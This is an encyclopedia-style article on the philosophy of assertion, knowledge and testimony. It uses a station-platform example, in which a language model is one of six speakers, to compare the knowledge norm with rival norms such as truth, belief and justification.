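# Honesty in speakers that assert what they do not know, and how far to trust them

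## Assertion, belief and knowledge: the background

To assert something is to claim that it is the case, for instance that oranges are citrus fruits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that people make assertions to pass on information, to coordinate what they do and to argue. A hearer usually takes a firm assertion as a sign that the speaker has found something out, but with some speakers that sign is unreliable. A bluffer answers firmly without evidence, a spokesperson delivers a line that someone else wrote, and a language model (a computer program that generates text) can output a firm claim with or without a basis for it. Philosophers of language ask what such speakers are doing with their words, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask what a hearer can learn from them.

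### One question, six speakers

A traveller on a station platform asks when the last train leaves and gets the answer "At 23:40." Any of six speakers might have given it.

- A clerk who has checked tonight's timetable. The train does leave at 23:40.
- A misled clerk, who read the time off an old timetable. The operator has since moved the last train to 23:25.
- A liar, who knows that the last train leaves at 23:10 and wants the traveller to miss it.
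- A bluffer: a bystander who has no idea when the train leaves but answers firmly to seem helpful.
- A doubting clerk, who repeats the time on the official notice although he does not believe it. He has no evidence against the notice, only a hunch that the train will not run.
- A language model on the traveller's phone, with no timetable to hand.

### Uttering a sentence and asserting it

Uttering a sentence is not enough to assert it. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. Someone who says "If the last train leaves at 23:40, we have time for a drink" utters the words "the last train leaves at 23:40" without claiming that it does. An actor who speaks the same words on stage does not claim it either. Similarly, someone who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower while asleep has not promised anything (an example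 from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*). Harris and McKinney point out that someone who says "You can't park your car there" may be describing the local bylaws, giving an order, joking or acting in a play.

So a declarative sentence in a level tone gives the hearer only a presumption. The philosopher Peter Pagin builds his account of assertion on that presumption. He defines an assertion as an utterance that is informative on the face of it, meaning that hearers respond to its surface features by becoming more confident of what the speaker said, unless something stops them. All six answers on the platform have those surface features, so the traveller cannot tell them apart by how they sound.

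Neri Marsili gives a stricter definition in *The definition of assertion* (2024). A speaker asserts something when she utters an expression with that content, thereby presents the content as true, and commits herself to it. (A fragment like "At 23:40" can count, since the question it answers supplies the rest.) Marsili divides the commitment into two duties. The first, accountability, means that she is open to criticism if the claim turns out false. The second, discursive responsibility, means that she must meet a fair challenge, such as "How do you know?" or "Is that true?", by giving reasons, deferring to whoever supplied the information, or taking the claim back.

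A speaker can have one of the two duties without the other. Marsili imagines a dinner guest who bets aloud that two absent colleagues are in bed together, knowing that this is not why either is absent. The guest can dismiss the question "How do you know?", since the remark was only a guess, but still deserves blame for spreading a falsehood. In a debating contest, a speaker has to defend a thesis that she openly regards as false, and nobody may blame her for its falsity. The requirement that a speaker present the content as true answers an objection from Pagin. Someone who announces "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed" has accepted both duties, yet seems not to have claimed that Socrates never existed.

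"How do you know?" is also the practical test for telling assertions from guesses and suppositions. If the bystander had said "I'd guess 23:40", he could have replied "I don't, it's a guess", and the traveller would have had no complaint. Supposing commits a speaker to even less. Someone who says "Suppose it leaves at 23:40. Can we get a taxi at the other end?" is using the time only for planning, so asking how they know it would miss the point. The bluffer stated the time without qualification, so he owes the traveller an explanation of how he knows, which he cannot give.

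On this definition the liar and the misled clerk both assert, since a speaker can vouch for a claim without believing it. The clerk's claim is open to criticism because it is false, but he has an excuse, like Marsili's Bodo, a man in the Middle Ages who says, on the best science of his day, that the Sun goes round the Earth. The bluffer may well be gone before the traveller finds out. On Marsili's treatment of anonymous speakers, she is still entitled to blame him, though she may be unable to. But because he can leave before he is blamed, he has less reason to take care, and anyone who knows that has less reason to believe him.

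When someone quotes or reads aloud, the person who speaks may not be the person who vouches for the words. The sociologist Erving Goffman therefore separated the animator, who voices the words, from the author, who composed them, and the principal, who is socially responsible for them. *Participation* (2004) applies these roles to a story in which a boy called Chopper quotes another boy, Tony, and makes him look a coward. Chopper voices Tony's words without asserting them himself. When a press secretary speaks for a head of state, a speech writer may be the author and the head of state the principal. If the doubting clerk reads the notice out as a notice, he is the animator and the rail company is the principal. If he just answers "At 23:40" from behind the counter, it is less clear who the principal is, because the traveller may take him to be speaking for the company or vouching for the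 time himself.

### Belief, justification and knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person need not be thinking about such things to believe them, and calling them beliefs does not imply doubt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links believing a claim to a disposition to act as if it were true. For example, a traveller who believes departure is at 23:40 will order another coffee at 23:15.

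A person can think something likely without believing it outright. A football fan may consider the home team favourites but allow that they could well lose, so the fan has not settled the question of who will win. Epistemologists who analyse knowledge usually use "belief" to mean the outright, settled attitude.

Justification is the support that makes a belief proper to hold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and is sure, without any basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. The clerk who has checked has the support that William lacks. A person can also have good reason to believe something and still not believe it. The doubting clerk, for example, does not believe the official notice in front of him, though he has only a hunch against it.

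Epistemologists disagree about whether the support for a belief must lie inside the believer. Internalists count only what is in some sense inside her, such as her experiences and evidence. Externalists allow other facts to count, and one group of them, the process reliabilists, hold that a justified belief is one produced by a process that tends to yield true beliefs.

Knowledge requires truth as well. Nobody can know that the last train leaves at 23:40 if it leaves at 23:25, however carefully they looked it up. A familiar analysis therefore equates knowledge with justified true belief, but almost every epistemologist now thinks that this analysis fails. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample in which people searching for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. They had a reason to believe there was water there,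 and they were right, but only by luck, so they did not know it.

A small change to the train example gives the same result. If the old timetable gives 23:40, the operator moves the train to 23:25, and engineering works push it back to 23:40 for one night, then the misled clerk is right, and has good grounds, but still does not seem to know. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the analysis, but none has won general acceptance.

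Some philosophers deny even that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Albert, who answers a quiz question about the year of Queen Elizabeth's death with "1603". Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other history questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it and never forgot it, but does not believe it. Some opponents reply that Albert believes it tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it. A bystander on a platform who half remembers a timetable from years of commuting could be in Albert's position, but the bluffer discussed here has no such memory.

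On the usual view, with belief required and luck excluded, the speakers compare as follows.

| Speaker | Believes the claim? | Has good grounds? | Knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who has checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misled clerk | Yes | Yes, if nothing gave away the timetable's age | No: the claim is false |
| Liar | No | No | No |
| Bluffer | No | No | No, even if the time happens to be right |
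| Doubting clerk | No | Yes | No: he lacks the belief |
| Language model | Open | No timetable; otherwise open | Open |

### Testimony

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone something, in or out of court, considered as a source of knowledge for the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases. In both, Fred, whom Wilma has long known to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In the first case, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, quite out of character, and it happens to be true. Wilma hears the same words and is just as careful both times, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first case. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes this to show that the epistemic status of a hearer's belief depends partly on what went on in the speaker.

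If we replace the honest Fred with a clerk who has checked, and the other with a lucky bluffer, the traveller is in Wilma's position. She might not care whether the speaker knows, so long as she catches the train. Plato raised this doubt in the *Meno*, in a passage that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places in the early history of the subject. He asked whether travellers should follow a guide only if he knows the way, or whether a true belief is enough. The lucky bluffer gets her home as surely as the clerk does, but she has to choose between them before she learns how things turned out, so she can't base her choice on the bluffer's luck.

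Philosophers also disagree about what counts as testifying. C. A. J. Coady requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly, which would exclude someone who is bluffing. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the first, a speaker testifies if he reasonably intends to convey some information. In the second, an act of communication is testimony for a hearer if she reasonably takes it to convey that information, whatever the speaker intended. The second sense could cover a language model's answer, if the answer counts as an act of communication.

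### How a language model comes to output a claim

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it has a whole answer. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

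A model with only this training may follow a question with anything that could come next in written text, such as another question. Developers therefore train it further. People score its answers, or a program does, sometimes by checking them against a known result, and developers then adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

When the traveller asks the model her question, both sorts of training can make a reply of the form "The last train leaves at ..." very probable, because questions like hers usually get replies like that and because raters may favour a direct answer. If the model has tonight's timetable in the text before it, nearly all the probability may fall on 23:40. If it doesn't, the probability may be spread over dozens of plausible late-evening times, with, say, six per cent on 23:40. The program picks a time in either case, and the traveller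 can see exactly the same sentence on her screen. She doesn't see the spread of probabilities, which would have helped her judge the answer. Training can also make "I don't have the timetable" the likely reply, but a declarative sentence can take the same form whether or not there are good grounds for it.

The same thing happens in real cases. According to the Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an Australian firm asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks. A day before the deadline, the firm sent its application to the address ChatGPT had given, which looked valid but did not exist, and the commissioner refused to give it more time. A chatbot can also be wrong when it has a timetable to hand. Travel Weekly's *Is AI coming for tour operator and travel advisor jobs?* reports that a British tour operator's trip to Japan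 went wrong late one night in Yamagata after ChatGPT misread a bus schedule.

Popular accounts often conclude too much from how chatbots produce text. AFAR's magazine guide *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes chatbots as stringing together likely words and adds that they cannot tell true from false. The description omits the training on ratings, and the claim about truth does not follow from it, because a system that predicts text might or might not learn to keep track of what is true.

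Whether the model has a belief about the train depends partly on what belief is. On representational accounts, a believer has an internal state that stands for the claim and plays the right part in inference and planning. On dispositional accounts, belief consists in the whole pattern of what someone does and would do, and the inner workings are incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispositional view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines, though nobody knows what is inside his head. The steps above describe how developers arrive at a model's internal numbers, but not what states those numbers make up or how far the model's behaviour matches a believer's.

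## The rule that one must know what one asserts

Of the people who might have told the traveller "At 23:40", only the clerk who had checked the timetable knew it was true. On the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, he was also the only one entitled to say it. In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) looked for the rule or rules that govern assertion and settled on one. He restated it in a 2000 book, using p for whatever the speaker claims: "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p." Philosophers call this rule the knowledge norm.

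The rule sets a minimum standard for flat statements. It doesn't oblige people to assert everything they know, and a speaker who follows it can still be rude or indiscreet. Williamson thinks norms that have nothing special to do with assertion can also override the rule. He imagines shouting "That is your train" to someone who has only moments to catch it, when he thinks it is probably the right train but is aware that he doesn't know. He may do well to shout. He compares a speaker who asserts without knowing to someone who gives a command without the authority to do so.

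### How a rule can make an act what it is

Williamson holds that the rule is constitutive of assertion, in the way that the rules of chess make chess the game it is. An utterance is an assertion because the speaker is subject to this rule in making it, whether or not she obeys it, so a bluffer still asserts. Reiland points out that this holds even when the breach is deliberate. A liar is still asserting, just as a basketball player who fouls on purpose is still playing basketball, because the rules remain in force for both.

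Philosophers who follow John Searle use "constitutive" differently, for a rule that is a definition. To checkmate is to attack the king so that no move can save it. Nobody can do that incorrectly, since an attack that leaves the king an escape isn't checkmate. If the knowledge norm were a rule of that kind, nobody could assert what they did not know, and there would be no lies. Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, clears up the confusion by separating an order from a definition. Williamson's rule is the order, and speakers can break it. The unbreakable part is the definition of asserting, which is that a speaker asserts something if and only if, in saying it, she comes under that order. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, argues that Williamson's conception is better than Searle's even for games.

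Marsili doubts that calling the knowledge norm "constitutive" adds much. In football, a player who takes a free kick may not touch the ball again until someone else has. Without that rule football would, strictly speaking, be a slightly different game, so even this minor rule is constitutive. If we call a rule constitutive, then, we explain only why it applies. The knowledge norm would apply to assertions because they are assertions, whereas "Don't speak with your mouth full" applies to them only as it applies to questions and bets.

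Williamson supposed that assertion has such a rule to see what it would explain, but did not claim to prove it. The case for the rule therefore depends on how well it explains the way people talk, and on whether anything else explains this equally well.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, yet it would be true if it were raining and the speaker hadn't noticed. A friend can say this about the speaker without oddity, and the speaker can suppose it herself: "If it is raining but I don't know it, I'll get soaked when I go out." The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made such sentences famous. Their meaning contains no contradiction, so the trouble seems to come from asserting them. Williamson derives the absurdity of asserting them from his rule in four steps.

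1. A speaker may assert the whole sentence only if she knows that the whole of it is true.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both the case knows each of them. So she knows that it is raining.
3. Nobody can know a falsehood. So the second half of the sentence is true, and she does not know that it is raining.
4. She would have to both know and not know that it is raining, which is impossible. So she can never be entitled to assert the sentence.

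If knowing something involves believing it, similar steps rule out "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

Less demanding rules don't give this result so directly. The sentence can be true, so a rule that required only truth would sometimes permit it. A speaker can also have good grounds for both halves, for example when she has strong evidence for something and equally strong evidence that she does not know it.

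The best rival explanation is Moore's own. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* recounts, he thought that when you assert something "you imply, though you don't assert, that you know" it. The speaker thus implies in the first half of the sentence that she knows it is raining, and in the second half denies that she knows. This explanation needs no rule, only the fact that asserting something implies that one knows it. Williamson replies that the rule explains this fact too, because in general people who do something that requires authority represent themselves as having it, as an officer does in giving an order.

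Tsohatzidis, in *Three Problems for the Knowledge Rule of Assertion*, attacks the derivation itself. Helen Wilson has lost her memory and no longer knows her own name. She can say "John is hiding and Helen Wilson doesn't know that he is hiding" without sounding odd. It would be absurd for her to say "John is hiding and I don't know that he is hiding", though the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances. Tsohatzidis argues that if the absurdity came from the impossibility of knowing the whole conjunction, both sentences should sound equally bad.

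A defender of the rule can fairly reply that Helen does break it, since she can't know both that John is hiding and that Helen Wilson doesn't know it. But she can't notice the breach, because she doesn't know that she is Helen Wilson. If she said "I" instead of "Helen Wilson", the breach would be plain to her and to everyone listening.

Tsohatzidis also describes a speaker who reasons that if she is gullible, others must be lying to her without her noticing. She admits that she is gullible and concludes, "People lie to me and I don't know that they do." The conclusion has Moore's form but sounds sensible, perhaps because we hear it as "people lie to me, and on each occasion I fail to spot it", and a person can know both halves of that. John N. Williams (2017), in *Assertion and Its Many Norms*, offers a more everyday example. Someone asked about the trains replies, "They are running. But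 don't quote me, I don't know it for a fact." Williams hears a flat assertion followed by a proper disclaimer. It is at least as natural to hear the disclaimer as making the claim tentative, in which case the rule no longer applies to it. Williamson said that something is wrong with *every* assertion of Moore's form, which is hard to maintain unless these examples can be explained away. They count less against the idea that a speaker who makes a flat claim and stands by it cannot also disclaim knowledge.

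### The lottery

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. The organisers have held the draw but not announced the result. The chance that your ticket lost is 999,999 in 1,000,000. An acquaintance who has worked this out, and knows nothing more, tells you flatly, "Your ticket did not win." Williamson thinks you would be entitled to some resentment when you found out that your acquaintance had only calculated the odds.

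1. The acquaintance's assertion is improper.
2. It is very probably true, and the evidence for it is excellent. Adding tickets would bring the probability as close to 1 as you like without making the assertion proper. So neither a lack of truth nor a low probability explains what is wrong with it.
3. The acquaintance does not know that your ticket lost, since the odds are the same for every ticket, including the winner.
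4. The knowledge norm therefore explains the impropriety. It also explains why "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would have been fine, since the acquaintance does know that.

Williams gives a different explanation. When you hear the flat statement, you assume that the speaker has some evidence besides the odds. For instance, he might have glanced through the results in the newspaper and not recognised your number. That would not give him knowledge, but it would be more evidence than he actually has. This explanation is plausible because you already knew the odds, so the remark would have been pointless unless he had news.

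To tell the two explanations apart, we can use a case in which everyone knows that the speaker has only the odds to go on. Williams describes a man who has bought a lottery ticket. When a friend says, "Don't get your hopes up!", he nods and says gloomily, "My ticket won't win." He doesn't know that it won't, or he probably wouldn't have bought it, but his friend hears nothing improper. This suggests that the acquaintance was at fault for misleading you about his evidence. Williams also imagines reassuring someone who is suddenly afraid that all the oxygen in the room will collect in one corner. It is right to say "That won't happen," although the grounds are again a matter of probability. Defenders of the rule can reply that we know the oxygen won't collect there, but they must then explain why we don't know that a ticket in a large enough lottery has lost.

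Even some defenders of the rule put little weight on lottery cases. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, calls this evidence "less probative" because people's judgements about the cases differ.

### "How do you know?" and "I don't know"

A hearer can almost always respond to a flat statement by asking "How do you know?" In asking this, the hearer assumes that the speaker does know, even if she was talking only about the weather. Peter Unger, writing in the 1970s, noted that she can't avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. More bluntly, the hearer can question her authority by asking "Do you know that?" or deny it by saying "You don't know that!" Williamson's explanation is that hearers expect speakers to follow the rule, so challenging a speaker's knowledge also challenges her right to make the statement.

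Benton adds other habits of speech. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" get the same answers. Someone who can't answer the first question says "I don't know", although the question is about the meeting, not her. A speaker who doesn't know can say "Amia went home early, I think." But "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" is bizarre, because someone who knows doesn't need "perhaps".

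The best rival explanation of why hearers ask "How do you know?" is that they want reasons. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, notes that once a speaker has given her reasons, nobody goes on, "I see that you have excellent reasons, but how do you know?" Others object that the argument from "How do you know?" would also show that speakers must be certain, since "Are you certain?" is another common response to an assertion. Defenders reply that "Do you know when the train leaves?" is a normal way to ask for the time of a train, while "Are you certain when the train leaves?" is not. Williams points out, however, that "What time do you think it is?" also gets people to tell the time, and nobody concludes from this that speakers need only have an opinion.

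The reply "I don't know" seems to be better evidence for the rule than the challenges are. Asked whether a friend's lottery ticket won, someone who has only the odds will naturally say "I don't know", although she has excellent grounds for "No". If good grounds were all that a speaker needed, not knowing would be a poor excuse for not answering. But Williams's account of the lottery can also explain this reply, because a flat "No" would suggest that she had seen the result.

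Jonathan Adler found a subtler pattern, which Benton discusses. A player in a murder game asserts that Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was the wrench (or both). Another player replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett to have used. The reply rules out one way the first claim could be true, so it ought to make that claim less probable. Suppose the first player's evidence gave a probability of 0.60 to "Scarlett with the wrench", 0.20 to "Scarlett with something else", 0.15 to "someone else with the wrench" and 0.05 to none of these. Her claim then had a probability of 0.95. Once the reply rules out the first possibility, her claim has 0.35 of the remaining 0.40, so its probability falls to 0.875.

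If speakers needed only a high probability, say 0.9, to assert something, she should now take her claim back. In practice, nobody hears the reply as an objection. The players treat both statements as settled and conclude from them that either Scarlett did it some other way or someone else used the wrench. People who share what they know would reason like this, but it is hard to see why people who share only what they find probable would.

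### Claiming to know and being required to know

Graham is willing to grant that the linguistic evidence may well show that whoever asserts a claim represents herself as knowing it. But Williamson and Benton need the further thesis that she may assert the claim only if she knows it. They argue for this rule on the ground that it best explains why she represents herself as knowing the claim.

Graham describes another explanation, from Peter van Elswyk, who holds that a plain sentence such as "Whales are mammals" contains a silent "I know" as part of its grammar. On this theory, "Whales are mammals, but I don't know that they are" clashes because of what the words mean, and "Whales are mammals, I know" sounds redundant because the speaker has in effect said "I know" twice. Some languages require word-parts that show how the speaker knows something, which lends the idea some support. Graham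 does not defend the theory, but uses it to show that asserting could convey knowledge without any rule that required knowledge. Similarly, someone who walks into a shop represents herself as interested in buying something, but nobody thinks she must leave if she isn't.

So the decisive evidence has to be about which assertions people allow each other to make. Graham argues that our social norm for assertion, the rule that people in a community accept and enforce, however mildly, does not require knowledge, because it does not even require truth. This could be so even if Williamson were right about what makes an act an assertion. Similarly, professional basketball has rules against contact, but referees seldom enforce them, so someone who had read only the rulebook would be wrong about what players are allowed to do.

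### Reasonable mistakes and lucky truths

The misled clerk is a counterexample of the kind Graham has in mind. If nothing showed that his timetable was old, he did what a clerk should do, yet what he said was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a starker case. A friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say that you have a cat at home. Unknown to you, thieves have just emptied your house and taken the cat. It is hard to see what else you should have said. Under a rule that required only truth, the permitted answer would have been that you have no cat at home, which would have been a lie, because you believed you had one.

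A speaker can also be right by luck. You glance at a café clock, which shows 4:35, and tell someone the time. It is 4:35, but the clock stopped days ago. Most philosophers would say you didn't know the time, so you broke the knowledge norm, yet your answer seems beyond reproach.

Williamson replies that these speakers broke the rule but shouldn't be blamed for it, because a person can reasonably do something impermissible if she reasonably but wrongly believes it is permissible. Keith DeRose makes the same point by distinguishing primary propriety, which a speaker has if she complied with the rule, from secondary propriety, which she has if she had good reason to think she was complying. The clerk has only secondary propriety. A bluffer who knew the answer but had every reason to think he didn't would have only primary propriety.

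Someone can plausibly break a rule without being to blame. John Turri and Peter Blouw asked people about Doreen, who is driving at 65 miles per hour where the limit is 55, but whose speedometer shows 55 because of a mechanic's mistake. Almost nobody thought she deserved criticism, and about half denied that she was doing anything incorrect. But when people could say that she had broken a rule inadvertently, well over 90 per cent did. Benton concludes that critics of the knowledge norm have probably made the same mistake when they see that a speaker has an excuse and infer that she broke no rule. Srinivasan supports this reply more generally by arguing that people can blamelessly violate any norm, because they have no privileged access even to their own minds. This would include a rule that required good grounds, since a careful speaker may misjudge how good her grounds are.

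This shows that the knowledge norm could survive the counterexamples, but not that there is such a norm. Whatever we think of Doreen, we are sure she broke a rule because there is a speed limit. Assertion has no written rule, and our judgements about cases are a large part of the evidence for what its rule is. A critic can therefore say that if reasonably taking oneself to know is enough to make an assertion acceptable, the rule should simply say so. Williams adds that although Williamson likens speakers who knowingly break the rule to cheats, someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks she knows has not cheated, so it is unclear what the criticism of her is. It is true that she was wrong, but that may only mean that she did not achieve her aim.

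Graham also cites experiments in which most people judged a reasonable but false assertion permissible. Most of those people, when given the option, declined to say that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently. He concludes that the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones need less. On that view, the clerk was allowed to give his answer, but it fell short of the best, so he should correct it once he hears of the change. This explains the clerk's case at least as well as the theory that he broke a rule and had an excuse. It is also compatible with the habits of speech that Benton collected, since hearers will naturally ask how a speaker knows something if people mostly assert in order to pass on knowledge.

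### No special rule at all

Asserting is an action, so the rules for actions in general already apply to it. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, apply this idea to practical advice, which they regard as an exception to the knowledge norm. On their rule, a speaker may assert a claim only if she should act as though it were true, and she can meet that condition without knowing what would be best. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, goes further and argues that assertion needs no rule of its own.

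Some philosophers had already tried to explain this requirement without a special rule for assertion. Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach each proposed that one must assert only what one knows because one must believe only what one knows and must assert only what one believes. Brian Ball objected that "must" has a different meaning in each premise, first setting a standard for good beliefs and then making a moral demand for sincerity. Peter Pagin appealed to the general wrong of misleading people. Greenberg replies that this leaves out a different criticism, which we make when we tell a speaker that she wasn't in a position to say what she said.

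He traces that criticism to a general rule that people should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs, meaning beliefs that lack good evidence, are false or fall short of knowledge. In 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, called an early election to enlarge her majority, but lost her majority instead. A critic could say that she should not have called the election, because she lacked good evidence that she would gain seats. That criticism applies to her action as well as her belief, and she would not have faced it if she had held the belief without acting on it.

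Suppose a tourist asks the way and you sincerely reply that the station is round the corner. You are acting on your belief that it is, so if the belief is faulty, the act is too, for the same reason as May's. If any belief that falls short of knowledge is faulty, this general rule covers sincere assertions about lottery tickets and unnoticed rain, and it explains why hearers ask "How do you know?" Those who think truth or good grounds are enough can define "faulty" accordingly, and their dispute with Williamson then continues as a dispute about action.

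Jessica Brown argued that the standards for asserting and for acting differ. In one example, Sally has checked the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She would prefer an express, but it doesn't matter much, so she has good enough grounds to board. Then a stranger tells her that he absolutely must catch an express, and now it seems that she can't simply assure him that this is one. Greenberg accepts both judgements but denies that they count against his view. Boarding the train and telling the stranger are two actions based on the same belief, and she needs better grounds for telling him because more is at stake.

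Greenberg's account differs most from Williamson's on speakers who do not believe what they say. Under the knowledge norm, a liar breaks the same rule as someone who asserts what she believes before she knows it. Greenberg finds this implausible. If someone hiding Jews under the floorboards tells a Nazi that there is nobody there, it would be strange to object that she did not know it to be true. Williamson can say that more important considerations override the rule, but Greenberg thinks that her lack of knowledge does not count against her at all. Where a lie is wrong, it is wrong because it deceives. The bluffer on the platform is also at fault for deceiving. He had no belief about the last train, so he was not acting on a faulty one. The traveller's complaint is that he led her to think he had found out.

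## Other rules, and people who properly assert what they do not believe

The clerk with the old timetable broke Williamson's rule, yet it is hard to say what he should have done differently. Anyone who thinks he did nothing wrong needs a rule that requires less than knowledge. On the usual view, knowledge requires truth, belief and good grounds, and the main rival rules each require only one of these.

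### Truth, belief and good grounds

Under the truth norm, one must assert something only if it is true. Matthew Weiner defended it in 2005 by pointing to predictions and to claims about the past that people infer from later evidence. A fan who says "They'll fall apart after half-time" doesn't know it, and a detective who says "He left by the window" may not either, but neither remark seems improper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson considered the truth norm the most significant rival to his own rule. The norm also leads to a demand for evidence, since a speaker who wants to say only what is true needs some way to tell what is true. By itself, though, it allows "Your ticket did not win" whenever the ticket lost. Weiner has to appeal to what hearers expect of a cooperative speaker to explain why people object to such remarks and why Moore's sentences are absurd.

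The truth norm also has odd results for the people on the platform. The bluffer follows it if 23:40 happens to be right, while the misled clerk breaks it. *Reasonable Assertions* attributes the appeal of such rules to confusing the norm of a practice with its goal. An archer aims at the target but breaks no rule of archery by missing it. Marsili also treats truth as what makes an assertion successful. If truth is only the goal, the misled clerk failed at what he was trying to do but did nothing forbidden.

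The belief norm requires speakers to be sincere, asserting only what they believe. Kent Bach and Frank Hindriks hold it, and used it as one of the premises in trying to derive the knowledge requirement. The liar and the bluffer break the norm, but the misled clerk does not. It also explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. Its weakness is that it places no restriction on how a belief was formed. Someone with a strong hunch about the train could announce it as flatly as the clerk who has checked, and we could criticize the hunch but not the assertion.

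The justification norm requires good enough grounds for an assertion. Igor Douven requires that the claim be rationally credible for the speaker, and argues that this rule explains most of the linguistic evidence as well as Williamson's does, and more simply. Jonathan Kvanvig requires a justified belief. Ram Neta requires the speaker to justifiably believe that she *knows*. All three versions permit you to say that you have a cat at home when, without your knowledge, thieves have just taken it. They have more trouble with the lottery, where it seems wrong to say flatly that a ticket will lose, even though the grounds are excellent. Their defenders also have to explain what is defective about a false assertion, since even a blameless speaker takes it back.

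Jason Stanley instead proposes that speakers should assert only what they are certain of. "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds bad too, so if Moore's sentences support the knowledge norm, this one seems to support a stricter norm. But requiring certainty would forbid even more of what people ordinarily say than the knowledge norm does.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, requires neither belief nor truth for proper assertion. Under her Reasonable to Believe Norm, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and this must be at least part of why she would assert it. The second condition excludes people whose good grounds play no part in what they say. Suppose a clerk has read tonight's timetable, which lists the last train at 23:40, but answers "23:40" to every question about trains just to get rid of people. When someone asks about the last train, it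 is reasonable for him to believe his answer, but he would have given it even if he had not read the timetable.

### What a speaker takes on

Another tradition explains assertion by its consequences for the speaker. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath, because the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim is false, unless she has a sufficient excuse. Robert Brandom later developed the view that to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Marsili's two duties, to answer for a falsehood and to either meet a fair challenge or withdraw the claim, belong to this tradition.

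The rules discussed so far concern what a speaker needs before she speaks, whereas the commitment view concerns what she owes afterwards. Marsili points out that neither duty requires her to be sincere. A liar takes on both, just as a swindler is bound by a contract he signs. The duties do give speakers a reason to be careful, since false assertions damage their reputation as informants.

To get a rule from this, we need a further premise, for example that people should not take on obligations they cannot meet. Mikkel Gerken has proposed a similar rule, that a speaker must be able to give adequate reasons for her belief in what she asserts. The context determines which reasons are adequate. The bluffer breaks this rule because he cannot give such reasons when the traveller asks how he knows. If the rule required only reasons and not belief, the doubting clerk would satisfy it, because he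 can point to the notice.

Defenders of the commitment view also have to say what counts as a challenge. Brandom counts only assertions that conflict with the speaker's, such as "No, it leaves at 23:25." Marsili thinks this is too narrow and also counts questions like "Is that true?" The platform case supports Marsili. The traveller has no information that conflicts with the bluffer's answer, so on Brandom's version she could not make him defend it, even though she needs him to more than anyone.

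### The creationist teacher

Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella believes on faith that creationism is true and the theory of evolution false, and she admits that the scientific evidence against her is overwhelming. She does not think she should impose her religion on other people, especially her pupils, and she thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence best supports. So in a biology lesson she tells the class, "Modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus," although she does not believe it.

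Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. On her definition, quoted in *Against selfless assertions* (Milić, 2016), the speaker does not believe the claim, for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. She asserts it because she is aware that all the available evidence supports it very well.

Lackey sees nothing to criticise in such a speaker. If she is right, and if knowing something requires believing it, people can properly assert what they do not know. Stella is a harder case for Williamson than the misled clerk, because he can say that the clerk reasonably took himself to know, but Stella didn't take herself to know. Lackey first used such cases in 1999 to argue that hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. Stella's pupils do seem to learn from her, whereas Wilma learned nothing from Fred's lucky invention. The difference may be that what Stella says comes from the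 evidence.

Martin Montminy replies that Stella does assert improperly, but that breaking a linguistic rule is a minor offence compared with neglecting her professional duty, so she makes the right choice. He likens her to Williamson's man who shouts "That is your train" without knowing that it is. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, says that all parties accept that norms of assertion can give way to more important things, such as saving a life. But the man shouts because he has no time to find out, and more evidence would put him in a better position, whereas Stella already has all the evidence anyone could ask for. Milić objects that Montminy has not shown the two cases to be alike, and that Lackey had already set the train case aside as a different sort of objection.

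Turri replies that Stella makes two assertions with one sentence. One is on behalf of science educators, who know that it is true, and the other is on her own behalf and is improper. To illustrate the second, he imagines her adding "Speaking just for myself here", which would make the sentence a lie. Milić answers that Stella did not add this, so Turri still has to show that she made a separate assertion of her own.

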